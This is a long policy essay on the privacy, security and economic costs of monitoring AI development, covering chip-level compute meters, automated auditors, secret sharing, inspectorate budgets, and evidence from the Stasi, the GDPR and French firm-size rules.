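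Bostrom makes much the same point against his own idea of universal surveillance. He says the system could help despots survive a rebellion. It could also let an intolerant majority or a dominant ideology impose itself on every part of life, because people with unpopular beliefs could no longer stay anonymous. He thinks people might become guarded and bland if they believed everything was on the record. He also quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in homes that officials switch on only with a warrant. Sanchez argues that even if officials respected the law for years, the cameras would be hard to remove and would still be there when worse people took over. Bostrom calls a system like this, built but not yet abused, "turnkey totalitarianism".

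How the state acts on a warning matters as much as how it gets one. Bostrom suggests that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. The detector in the earlier example flagged a thousand innocent developers for every offender, so a frightened government using it could lock up far more than a hundred innocent people per offender before anyone improved it.

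O'Gara and colleagues partly defend chip monitoring on the grounds that authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, so it is unclear how much extra control it would give them. That seems right for a regime that already watches everybody, but it is less reassuring for a democracy, which would be building a surveillance capability it doesn't have.

### A store worth stealing from

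In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employees' records, announced that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. Applicants for secret work had described their debts, drug use, mental health and foreign friends. The files also covered almost two million people who had not applied themselves, mostly applicants' spouses and partners. The hackers took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints, which, unlike passwords, can't be changed. American officials blamed China. The Washington Post reported that the CIA withdrew some of its officers from the embassy in Beijing because comparing the stolen files with the list of diplomats might have revealed who was a spy.

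A government can create a similar weakness without storing anything itself. Since 1994 American phone companies have had to build their networks so that the authorities can tap calls with a court order. In November 2024 the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency said that hackers linked to China had broken into several of these companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records, listened to a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about the authorities' surveillance requests. Officials then advised Americans to use encrypted messaging, although their agencies had complained about it for years.

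A store of the world's code would be a better target than either. Whoever broke into it would get the passwords and unfixed security flaws of thousands of companies. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an agency with the power to restrict chips would be a target too, since an intruder could use that power to disrupt legitimate work. They also describe a danger specific to AI. If a monitoring system meant to slow a race leaked one developer's discoveries, that developer's rivals could use them to move faster, and even the fear of leaks might push developers to hurry.

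### Monitoring that reveals little

The strongest reply to all this is that a monitoring system needn't collect much. A government that had banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, would need to know how much arithmetic the chips did and whether they were training a model, but it wouldn't need the code.

A meter inside each chip could count arithmetic operations, data moving in and out of memory, and traffic to other chips. A small security module would sign the totals with a private key, a secret number that never leaves the chip. Anyone with the matching public key could then verify that the totals came from that chip and had not been altered since. If 8,000 chips each recorded 10²¹ operations in a month while running at a steady high speed and in constant contact with one another, that would look very much like a single training run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well over the limit.

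Some questions can't be answered from totals, such as whether a developer trained a model on data about making weapons. For these, O'Gara and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read. The government would load its test, the developer would load the model, and only the result would come out. The government wouldn't see the model, and the developer couldn't train the model to pass the test because it wouldn't see the questions.

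An automated auditor would extend this idea to code and agent logs. An AI model would run on a sealed machine at the company, read everything, and compare it with a published list of rules. If it found no violation, it would send only a signed message that it had finished the check. If it found one, it would send the rule's number and the place to look, and a human could then ask to see that part. Engineers could also physically limit how much the machine can send. An auditor limited to one yes or no a day would send 365 bits a year, about 46 letters of text, so even a corrupt one could hardly leak a company's best methods.

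With the earlier detector, an automated auditor would cut the number of innocent developers whose work officials look at from 50 million a year to 50,000. Those 50,000 would have no more privacy than before, and the auditor would look for whatever its rules specified. A government that added encrypted messaging to those rules could very efficiently find the people who write it. The company would need a way to check that the auditor was running the published rules and nothing else.

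Even the chip totals would reveal when a company was training its next model and roughly how large the model was, which its rivals would want to know. Governments would also have to accept the same meters on their own military chips or leave rival governments unsure how those chips were being used. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to be especially sensitive.

### Who would hold the keys?

The US government tried something like this in the 1990s, when the NSA developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let the government listen if it could show it had the authority. Each chip's key was to be split between the Commerce Department's standards agency and the Treasury so that neither could listen alone, but both departments answered to the same president. O'Gara and colleagues say the chip never caught on because people objected to the intrusion and found technical weaknesses.

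The meters avoid part of this problem because the signing key can stay in the chip. But the chip would have to generate the key itself, since a factory that installed it could keep a copy and forge reports. A public register would list the matching public keys.

Stored logs are more difficult, because somebody has to be able to open them after a serious incident. Secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, lets several parties control access together. Suppose the key to the logs is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and a court, an inspectorate and the company each know one other point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and find the key, but one alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. The inspectorate would need either the company's consent or the court's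 approval to open the logs, much as American inspectors generally do today.

Bostrom proposes a similar arrangement, "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system operates and each official sees only what she needs. He sees no fundamental barrier to it but leaves open how likely it is in practice. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could block any change to their monitoring software unless several countries had approved it. They also propose telling companies what information leaves their chips, publishing the design of the monitoring mechanism, and reviewing the rules at least once a year. Even if the mathematics guarantees that two parties have to agree, one government could still appoint both.

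Much of this did not exist when O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025. Chips already had counters, but their owners could reset them. Trusted execution environments had known leaks and were not designed to resist an owner who could take the hardware apart unsupervised. Nobody had settled how to combine reports from thousands of chips into a reliable account of one training run. It was also unclear whether a security module could detect forbidden work from the counters alone or would have to read the chip's memory, which would give it more data to leak. Barnett and colleagues gave automated auditors their lowest grade for readiness.

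The public may be just as slow to trust the system. A developer who doesn't understand the cryptography has only the government's word that nobody is reading her code, and people who believe they are being watched avoid certain topics even if they are wrong. A well-designed system could therefore protect almost everyone's privacy and still discourage a good deal of lawful work.

### What remains if only a few companies are monitored

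Limiting the scheme to frontier developers would exempt nearly everyone who writes software. It would cover about 5,000 technical staff, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, or roughly one ten-thousandth of the world's programmers. These people are well paid and often have lawyers, and their employers may already monitor them closely.

The chilling effect would shrink accordingly and might sometimes reverse. After OpenAI fired him, Mikita Balesni said that his former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders. They feared their employer, so a legal right to talk to an inspector might make them more willing to speak, provided the law also protected them afterwards.

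Exposure would shrink only if officials had no access to customers' data. Millions of people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and programmers ask coding assistants for help all day. An official who could read those conversations could get much of what universal monitoring was supposed to collect from just a handful of buildings. METR's agreement with Anthropic excludes customer data, and any government scheme would need a rule at least as strict.

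Thefts could become more damaging. A frontier developer's most valuable secrets would fit on a portable drive, and if the monitoring body kept its own copies of the weights, thieves would have a second place to steal them from. The theft of a dangerous model from the monitoring body would create the situation that monitoring was meant to prevent. Inspectors could avoid most of this risk by examining models on the company's premises and taking away only their notes.

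The government's leverage over the companies hardly shrinks. Officials with permanent access would know about every accident, internal quarrel and unreleased product, and could choose which to make an issue of. In June 2026 the administration got Claude Fable 5 withdrawn from the public without any published standard. It could presumably have asked for much more if it had also had a record of the company's embarrassments.

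The government is also a customer of the AI companies it would monitor. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* predicts that states will use frontier AI in their armed forces, intelligence services and police, and argues that the existing checks there are weak. Companies can't easily see how officials use their models, because government contracts often forbid them to keep the data. People who refuse orders have been one of the better safeguards. Several South Korean commanders did so during a constitutional crisis in 2024, but an AI model trained to obey might not. According to Forethought, a dispute between Anthropic and the American defence department has already brought autonomous weapons and surveillance to Congress's attention. A company in such a dispute would find it harder to refuse the government if the government could also inspect it, delay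 its next model or restrict its chips.

Privacy technology does little about this. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could enforce rules locally and refuse forbidden work, so no data would have to leave the building. This would protect privacy well, but whoever controlled the rules could still stop a company from working, even without knowing anything about the company.

It would help more to make the body that monitors AI companies independent of the agencies that buy from them, and to let courts overrule it and a legislature question its staff. Forethought also proposes requiring the government to log its own use of AI and having automated systems report suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. This would be hard because the uses most worth checking are often classified, but a government that considers continuous monitoring reasonable for AI companies would have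 some difficulty justifying an exemption for itself.

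## What would it cost in money and innovation?

An independent monitoring body would need a budget, and the people it watched would lose time and perhaps give up some projects. Bostrom, one of the few writers to put a price on universal surveillance, says that if his High-tech Panopticon cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He thinks the system would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

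### Checking the $140

In 2019 the world had about 7.7 billion people, so the total cost would have been about $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 per cent of world GDP, which was roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates. Bostrom's claim holds only if GDP is measured at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poor countries. World GDP is then about $135 trillion, and the cost is 0.8 per cent of it. This measure suits guards' wages but not cameras and chips, which cost much the same everywhere. The discrepancy is small, though, and the world economy has since grown enough that $140 a head would be about 1 per cent of GDP even at market rates.

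A bigger problem is that Bostrom only says what would follow if the price fell to $140. He doesn't really estimate the price or break the figure down. The tags would need replacing and charging, and they would need a network in places that now have no reliable electricity. At a modest one megabit a second, each would upload about four terabytes of video a year. The system would also need sensors in most buildings and vehicles, as well as its officers and drones.

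Staff costs depend almost entirely on how often the system raises an alarm. Suppose an officer costs $20,000 a year, works 1,600 hours and spends five minutes on each alarm. If each person sets off one alarm a month, the world needs about 4.8 million officers, who cost $96 billion, or $12 of the $140. If each person sets off one a day, it needs 146 million officers, who cost $2.9 trillion, nearly three times the whole budget.

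The saving is also doubtful. EU governments spend about 1.7 per cent of GDP on police, courts, prisons and fire services. If that share held worldwide, the Panopticon would have to cut this spending by 50 to 70 per cent to pay for itself, while also giving the police more alarms to answer. Potential victims of crime would save money too, so the claim isn't absurd. But Bostrom doesn't count the losses from people behaving differently under surveillance, which could be the largest cost.

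### Watching only software developers

It would cost a government or group of governments far less to monitor only the world's 48.4 million developers. The table gives a rough estimate, based on the volume of code on GitHub in the year to September 2026 and on assumed prices.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring program and storage | $60 for each of 48.4 million developers | $2.9 billion |
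| Automated reading | 34.3 billion commits, 20,000 tokens each, $5 per million tokens | $3.4 billion |
| Human review | One commit in 1,000 flagged, one hour each, 21,400 reviewers at $150,000 | $3.2 billion |
| Registration, enforcement, security and appeals | Half of the items above | $4.8 billion |
| **Government's total** | | **$14 billion** |
| Developers' own time | 36.5 million professionals, 10 hours each, $30 an hour | $11 billion |
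| **Total** | | **$25 billion** |

Reading the code would cost less than one might expect. *Compounding Intelligence* (Qureshi, 2024) gives 50 cents per million tokens as the price of using one open model. The table uses ten times that price because judging whether code is dangerous takes a better model. Even so, the estimate is probably already too low, because the volume of code is growing so fast. At September's rate, the government's total would be about $30 billion.

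Most of the uncertainty about the cost comes from developers' time. Ten hours a year, or half a per cent of a full-time job, is enough to register, answer a few questions and sometimes wait for a reviewer. Each further 1 per cent of professional developers' time would cost about $22 billion. A scheme that held back every change until somebody had approved it could easily waste 10 per cent, making the government's own spending a small part of the total.

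### Inspecting frontier developers

The cost of an inspectorate for about ten companies is easier to estimate, because similar bodies exist. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges its licensees a little over $300 per hour of staff time, including overheads. At 1,600 hours a year, that comes to about $500,000 per staff member.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | 10 at each of 10 companies, $500,000 each | $50 million |
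| Technical, legal and security staff | 150 people, $500,000 each | $75 million |
| Automated reading of agent logs | 10 billion tokens a day per company, $5 per million tokens | $183 million |
| **Government's total** | | **$308 million** |
| Companies' staff who deal with inspectors | 20 at each company, $500,000 each | $100 million |
| **Total** | | **$408 million** |

The inspectorate would cost more than the British and American AI testing bodies but less than the American nuclear and banking regulators. Britain's AI testing institute gets about $80 million a year and the American centre $10 million. The NRC spends somewhat under $1 billion, and the OCC, which supervises national banks, over $1 billion. The inspectorate's yearly budget would be about a tenth of the price of the chips in one very large data centre. If the companies paid for it, as nuclear plants and banks do for their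 inspectors, each would owe about $31 million.

Reading logs accounts for more than half of the government's total cost, and that estimate could be badly wrong. It covers ten billion tokens a day, a thousandth of what OpenAI alone could generate. Reading everything at OpenAI would cost $18 billion a year, though most of it would be customers' conversations, which inspectors should leave alone. In practice, inspectors would have to read samples or rely on the company's own monitoring.

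Monitoring compute would add relatively little to the cost. Sending two inspectors to each of 5,000 chip facilities for a week, four times a year, would cost about $500 million annually at the NRC's rate. Cameras and tamper-proof meters would cost extra, but even a few billion dollars would be far less than the cost of watching every developer.

Delay could cost a frontier developer more than inspection. A data centre with $3 billion of chips that last five years loses about $50 million in chip value each month. If the chips sit idle while officials consider a training run, a one-month wait costs more than a year of inspection, at about $41 million per company. The company could use the chips for other work in the meantime, but it could plan for that only if officials kept to a timetable. During the Fable 5 episode, nobody knew what would satisfy officials.

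### Informers in East Germany

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019), the best long-run study of surveillance, points against Bostrom's suggestion that universal surveillance might help beneficial customs grow where a lack of trust now holds them back. It examines the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which in the 1980s had about 142,000 unofficial informers in a population of some 17 million. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

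Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Simply comparing counties with many and few informers would mislead, because the Stasi may have sent informers where it expected trouble. Each district's Stasi office chose its own methods, while the central government decided nearly everything else, so policing should have been one of the few things that differed across the border. They predicted each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district, to remove the influence of the county's own characteristics. They then used a household survey to follow people who had lived in these counties in 1989.

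The share of informers in a county averaged 0.38 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.14 points. One standard deviation more had these effects after reunification:

- monthly income was €84 lower, or nearly 6 per cent;
- people spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed;
- the probability of becoming self-employed was 1.6 percentage points lower;
- trust in strangers fell by a tenth of a standard deviation.

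Political interest was already lower in 1990, and the income losses appeared by the mid-1990s, which fits the idea that damaged trust led to economic harm. But the results depend heavily on the method. Across all counties, trust was slightly higher where there were more informers, and self-employment was the same. Lichter and colleagues think the Stasi put more informers in places with better prospects, which would hide the harm. That is plausible, but their estimates rely on the assumption that neighbouring districts were otherwise alike.

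Inventors would be the most relevant group for software. *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), the first draft of a study that Lichter and colleagues published in 2021, reported fewer patents per head where there were more informers. The abstract of the published version does not mention patents, so that finding deserves little weight.

The study is a poor guide to the effects of software monitoring. The Stasi relied on people informing on their friends, and the state could keep suspects out of university or block their promotion. Less education seems to explain much of the lost income, and a program that scanned code would not keep anyone out of university. Everyone in the study had also lived under the Stasi, so the study compares more surveillance with less and doesn't measure the effect of introducing surveillance. It is most relevant to proposals that ask people to report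 on each other, such as Joy's wish for scientists to blow the whistle on their colleagues.

But if monitoring cut the output of the world's professional developers by the same 5.6 per cent, the loss would be about $120 billion a year, five times the estimated cost of the scheme. This is an illustration and not a forecast, but even a small drop in output could cost more than the reviewers and computers.

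### Apps after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, is closer to software. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It reports that about a third of available apps disappeared when the law took effect and that the rate at which new apps entered the store fell by 47 per cent. Using a model of the market, it estimates that the drop in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

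Most apps that left had few users, so hardly anyone would have missed them. The larger loss was the apps that developers never launched. If developers could predict success perfectly, higher costs would deter only failures, and usage would hardly fall. If they couldn't predict it at all, halving the number of new apps would also halve the number of future hits. Janßen and colleagues found something close to the second case. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell by nearly as large a percentage as the number of new apps overall.

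Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) argue that Google removed many of the missing apps itself. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps must support newer versions of Android, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. Over 100,000 apps disappeared on one day in late March, about two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the GDPR, much as it had before.

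This seriously weakens the claim about apps leaving. The evidence on new apps is stronger, because Janßen and colleagues show that entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up can't be the reason. However, Apple had tightened its rules against copycat and template-made apps in 2017, and entry began to fall well before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have been preparing for the law, or the market may have become crowded.

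The results of the study's survey of 650 German app developers are less dramatic but easier to interpret. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one that was already built. 85 per cent named administrative burdens as a difficulty of complying, and 48 per cent named additional costs. The survey missed anyone who had already given up, so it may understate the harm.

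Universal monitoring would probably affect small projects in a similar way, since registration and paperwork cost about the same for a tiny program as for a successful one. The GDPR also reduced what some developers could earn from advertising, which monitoring would not do, so the 47 per cent is best treated as an upper limit on what paperwork alone might cause. The point about unpredictability applies more directly to monitoring. In 1991 Linus Torvalds described the operating system that became Linux as "just a hobby", and a registration office would have had no reason to expect more of it. This evidence is of little help in judging the effects of monitoring only ten large companies.

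### French firms with 49 employees

Limiting the rules to large companies protects small ones but gives them a reason to stay small. In France, a firm with 50 employees must, among other things, set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of its payroll. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of firms with patents drops sharply just below this threshold. Innovation by firms just below it also increased less when demand grew in their export markets. Inventing something would have helped these firms grow past the threshold and brought them under the extra rules.

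Aghion and colleagues fitted a model to these data and calculate that the rules act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profit and reduce innovation in the whole economy by 5.7 per cent, which would lower yearly growth from about 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. They estimate the welfare loss at 2.2 per cent of consumption at least. The drop below the threshold is visible in the data, but the national figures depend on the model.

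The lost innovation was all incremental. Firms that expected a big breakthrough still pursued it, presumably because they would grow so far past 50 employees that the rules were worth accepting. The rules also pushed inventors towards labour-saving technology.

A compute threshold would affect far fewer companies than a rule about 50 employees, so the 5.7 per cent figure doesn't apply to it, but it would create similar incentives. A developer could stay just below 10²⁶ FLOP and would have a strong reason to look for methods that need less computation, much as French firms looked for ways to need fewer workers. Such methods make compute thresholds obsolete, so the threshold might become obsolete sooner because of the incentive it creates. Thresholds based on revenue, like California's $500 million, avoid this problem, but they can miss a well-funded company that has not yet sold anything.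 Increasing duties gradually with size would also help, because no single step would be worth avoiding.

### Who would pay

Existing estimates of the cost of AI laws mostly cover ordinary products rather than frontier research. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it forecast that an average "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, would cost about €170,000 to supply. It expected compliance to add €6,000 to €7,000, and having the system checked to add another €3,000 to €7,500. A firm with no quality management system would also need one, which a study for the Commission estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain.

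A start-up that spends €1 million a year would need between a fifth and a third of that to set up the quality system. A company with revenue of €1 billion would need at most about 0.03 per cent of its revenue. Reliable figures for frontier laws such as California's SB 53 are harder to find, because the companies don't publish what they spend. But even ten compliance staff at $500,000 each would cost only 1 per cent of revenue for a company that had just reached the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest companies.

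Large firms can gain from rules that their rivals can't afford. After the GDPR took effect, the economist Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites dropped about 15 per cent of the outside technology companies they used and tended to keep the bigger ones. The market for these services became about 17 per cent more concentrated, though that increase had faded by the end of 2018. Monitoring could give established companies a longer-lasting advantage, because they would already have the logs, the security staff and a working relationship with the inspectors.

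Academics would be worse off under a strict regime. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would require official approval even for a training run that 16 H100s could finish in about a week. Renting the chips at $2.50 each per hour would cost about $7,000. If two inspectors each spent two days checking the code and data, their time would cost about $10,000, more than the rental. A university group could also wait months for approval that a company's lawyers would have arranged in advance, and a doctoral student may not be able to wait that long.

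Open-source volunteers have no revenue to pay for monitoring. A volunteer who is sent a form and threatened with a fine can stop, and companies that depend on her code then have to maintain it themselves or do without. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't log what strangers do with the model afterwards, so a duty to keep continuous logs of its use would amount to a ban on publishing it. Some proponents of monitoring would welcome that for the most dangerous models, but it would also seriously hinder research on ordinary ones.

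A fair scheme would exempt small projects, provide free reporting software, and let a university or code-hosting site deal with officials on behalf of its users. These measures shift the cost to someone better able to bear it, but do little to reduce the time lost to waiting.

### What oversight might save

People who favour oversight reply that going without it also costs money. Hospitals and banks may hesitate to use AI that nobody independent has examined, and inspection could reassure them. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 70 per cent of people thought AI needed regulation and only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. But about two-thirds said they used it regularly, so a lack of trust is evidently not stopping most people. Businesses that would be liable for mistakes have more reason to hesitate, but inspection would do less to reassure them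 if the findings stayed secret.

A serious accident could also bring much harsher rules than anyone now proposes. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC stopped issuing licences for about a year, introduced many requirements and expanded its resident inspector programme. It did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012. The accident explains only part of this delay, because high costs and weak demand had already led utilities to cancel orders. Still, an industry that expects a similar reaction has a commercial reason to accept some inspection beforehand, provided the inspection makes an accident less likely.

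*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) makes a related argument for SB 53. It argues that governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait, and that a law that generates evidence about AI risks can ease this dilemma. Reports from a few companies are cheap compared with a badly designed licensing system, even if they are sometimes useless.

Qureshi, a critic of regulation, warns that premature and overly restrictive measures could stifle innovation, but he includes better evaluations and monitoring frameworks among the measures he considers sufficient to deal with the risks. He objects to holding AI development back, which he thinks would be futile because someone like a graduate student will eventually be able to train human-level AI on an ordinary university cluster. If he is right, a cheap inspectorate for ten companies would eventually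 have to expand to universities and small firms, at greater cost, or leave them unmonitored while their models became as capable as the ones it was set up to inspect.

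## Is continuous monitoring worse than the risk it addresses?

Even universal monitoring would do little harm compared with a catastrophe that killed much of humanity, or a tyranny that lasted for centuries. Whether monitoring is worse than the danger therefore depends mostly on how it would change the chances of those two disasters.

### Weighing two disasters

Over some fixed period, monitoring is worth having if

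Δp × L > Δq × M + R.

Here Δp is how much monitoring lowers the probability of a catastrophe, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. Δq is how much monitoring raises the probability of lasting oppressive rule, and M is the loss from such rule. R is the running cost of monitoring, including lost innovation.

The table applies this to universal monitoring over 30 years, using two sets of invented numbers. Losses are measured in years of world output. R is 1 per cent of output each year, roughly the cost of Bostrom's Panopticon.

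| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe without monitoring | 10% | 1% |
| Share of that risk that monitoring removes | One-fifth | One-tenth |
| Δp | 2 percentage points | 0.1 points |
| L | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Δp × L** | **20** | **1** |
| Δq | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| M | 500 | 500 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Δq × M + R** | **2.8** | **5.3** |
| Worth having? | Yes | No |

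The examples differ in how likely the catastrophe is, how much of the risk monitoring removes, and how much monitoring adds to the danger of oppression. Swapping one of these inputs at a time between the examples changes the conclusions only when that input is the probability of catastrophe. If the probability in Example A is 1 per cent instead of 10, the left side falls to 2 and monitoring is no longer worthwhile. If the probability in Example B is 10 per cent, the left side rises to 10 and monitoring becomes worthwhile.

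Running costs hardly affect whether monitoring passes the test. In Example A it would pass even if running it cost half of world output, and in Example B it would fail even if it were free.

The relative size of M and L matters more than their exact values. In Example B, monitoring is worthwhile if lasting oppression is less than 7 per cent as bad as the catastrophe, so someone who would much rather live under a tyrant than die could accept monitoring. Counting future generations makes both losses larger, because a lasting tyranny would oppress them too.

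The formula compares monitoring only with doing nothing, which is an important gap. If counting chips would already remove most of the risk, universal monitoring should get credit only for the additional risk it removes.

### Should anyone do this sum?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such sums are a bad guide to AI policy. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They say a well-founded probability comes either from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, and people's estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they find it unclear how anyone could put a number on breaking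 that principle.

This is a strong objection to presenting Example A as a finding. But a government that refuses to do the calculation still has to decide whether to monitor. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that restricting access to AI could make catastrophe more likely, which is a claim about the sign of Δp. The calculation at least helps identify which disagreements matter, but the most important input in these examples is the probability of catastrophe, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can estimate.

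The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), gives another reason why that probability is hard to estimate. If a person can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning may also lead people to prevent the disaster, and people who know of a workable route have good reason not to publish it. So the lack of a detailed scenario is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for, say, a bridge, but it isn't evidence of danger.

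### Power for whoever has the full model

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023), a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, responds to a proposal for safety standards and their enforcement. He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model, or a pen, impossible to misuse. Regulators who insisted on safety would therefore have to keep the model itself from the public and allow access only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The few people with the full model would have far more power than everyone else. Others would try to steal it, or would take jobs at the companies and agencies that controlled it. Howard thinks a board that licensed such models could become the most powerful group in the world.

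Much of this is an argument against licensing and restricted access, neither of which monitoring requires. Frontier AI is also already concentrated in a few companies. Howard complains that these companies would know far more than the governments trying to regulate them, and inspectors would narrow that gap. Monitoring could therefore lower the risk that a company dominates everybody else but raise the risk that a government does. Which effect is larger depends heavily on whether the inspectors answer to anyone besides the president or prime minister.

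Howard would rather regulate how people use AI, because he thinks a model can't harm anyone until somebody uses it. The Hugging Face attack weakens this argument because it happened during testing. Testing is a kind of use, but a law on medical or financial products would not have covered it.

Howard also argues that limits on computation are unenforceable, because volunteers could train a model together on their gaming computers. Yo Shavit, who has studied how chips could report on AI training, admits that exhaustive enforcement would mean policing people's personal computers, which he calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard concludes that the whole approach fails. One could equally conclude that governments should monitor data centres and accept that some training will go undetected. That is reasonable as long as the undetected training is too small to be dangerous, which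 may not remain true.

### Limits that break

Narayanan and Kapoor object to "nonproliferation", by which they mean limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that rich states can easily afford the computation, and that malicious developers can ignore a licensing rule. Like Barnett, they expect cheaper training to make monitoring data centres less practical and to push governments towards harsher methods.

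They also argue that such limits would make society fragile even while they worked. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, one flaw would expose them all, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people ran Windows. A society that relied on keeping a model secret would be badly prepared if somebody leaked it. And if only a few companies had the best models, only their staff could study them closely enough to do good safety research.

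They would instead make society better able to withstand harm. For example, AI might help a terrorist make a biological weapon, but the terrorist would still need materials and equipment, and restricting those protects people whether or not the terrorist uses AI.

Nielsen gives the best reply. He uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for cheap and simple instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. Whether something is such a recipe often depends on what defences already exist, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But Nielsen thinks some recipes might be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. His examples include self-copying machines that are easy to build and hard to stop. If such a recipe exists, the only protection may be to prevent people from developing it.

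Nobody knows whether superintelligence will arrive. If AI remains a normal technology, building defences is clearly the better policy, because defences also help against many other dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that for anyone who expects superintelligence, limiting access might even be necessary. They also admit that encouraging the release of open models, which they recommend, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

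Their argument applies less to monitoring that doesn't restrict anyone. An inspector who reads incident reports doesn't reduce the number of companies that build AI, provided small ones can afford to comply. They want governments to collect much more evidence about how people use AI and how it fails, and they support rules that would produce it.

### Why states might cheat

*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) describes three obstacles to any attempt to control AI development. Steven Koonin is a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former senior official in the US energy department.

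He discusses verification at greater length than any other obstacle. Like McGinnis, he thinks a ban on AI would be much harder to verify than one on nuclear weapons. Biological weapons fall in between, because DNA synthesis companies can at least screen orders for dangerous sequences. He thinks AI leaves almost no traces, and says nobody could tell a rented cluster training a 70-billion-parameter model from one forecasting the weather.

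That may be true for an outside observer and a model of that size, but it is much less true for frontier training, because satellites can photograph the data centres. Koonin overstates his case when he says inspectors would have no facility to inspect. His argument would be much stronger if a dangerous model needed only a small cluster.

Koonin also expects states to cheat. Governments signed one climate agreement after another and then missed their targets, because cutting emissions costs each country money now while the benefits are spread around the world. Restraint in AI would also reduce their military strength. Democracies would have to comply openly, while authoritarian states could cheat in secret, so an agreement might restrain only the democracies, the countries he least wants to restrain.

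But a government that believes superintelligence could kill its own population has a selfish reason to hold back, provided it can check that its rivals are doing the same, which is what monitoring is meant to allow. Koonin notes that a companion paper by the historian Niall Ferguson recommends a rapid US–China détente built on AI arms control. Both men think the problem is serious, but they disagree about whether states would keep such a bargain.

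The last obstacle is that people want the benefits of AI. A ban on nuclear weapons deprives nobody of medical care, but a halt to AI could delay better cancer diagnosis and new drugs, and Koonin doubts that voters would put up with it for long. This is a much stronger argument against halting development than against monitoring it, since monitoring by itself withholds no treatment from anyone.

Koonin still supports something close to continuous monitoring of American frontier developers. He sees merit in a proposal to supervise them as examiners supervise banks, with "continuous engagement, confidential disclosure", and the power to demand changes before a problem becomes a crisis. He warns that an AI company could escape supervision by moving abroad or publishing its models, whereas a bank depends on its charter and deposit insurance. He also thinks the paperwork could easily become a pointless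 ritual. But he would accept the scheme as a way to make American companies accountable, as long as nobody pretended that it controlled AI development worldwide.

### A network instead of a watchtower

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann look for ways to reduce catastrophic risk without giving any central body control. They take monitoring seriously, mainly because of the danger from biological weapons and, later, from tiny machines built molecule by molecule. They think detecting hostile work in a small laboratory would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state does.

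They compare three kinds of monitoring. In the first, the state watches everybody, which tends to lead to abuse. In the second, an idea from the writer David Brin, citizens also watch the state, which would restrain officials but leave nobody with much privacy. In the third, a decentralised network of programs monitors everybody and shows people nothing unless the data meet criteria that everyone agreed on beforehand. They prefer the network, though they admit it would be difficult to build.

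Peterson and colleagues' example of an early attempt is ThinThread, a system that the NSA official William Binney started. It encrypted data about individuals, and officials could decrypt the data only if a judge found probable cause to connect the target with serious crime. The NSA cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked these protections. They present this as a missed opportunity, but it also shows that an agency could remove the safeguards from their own plan and keep the surveillance.

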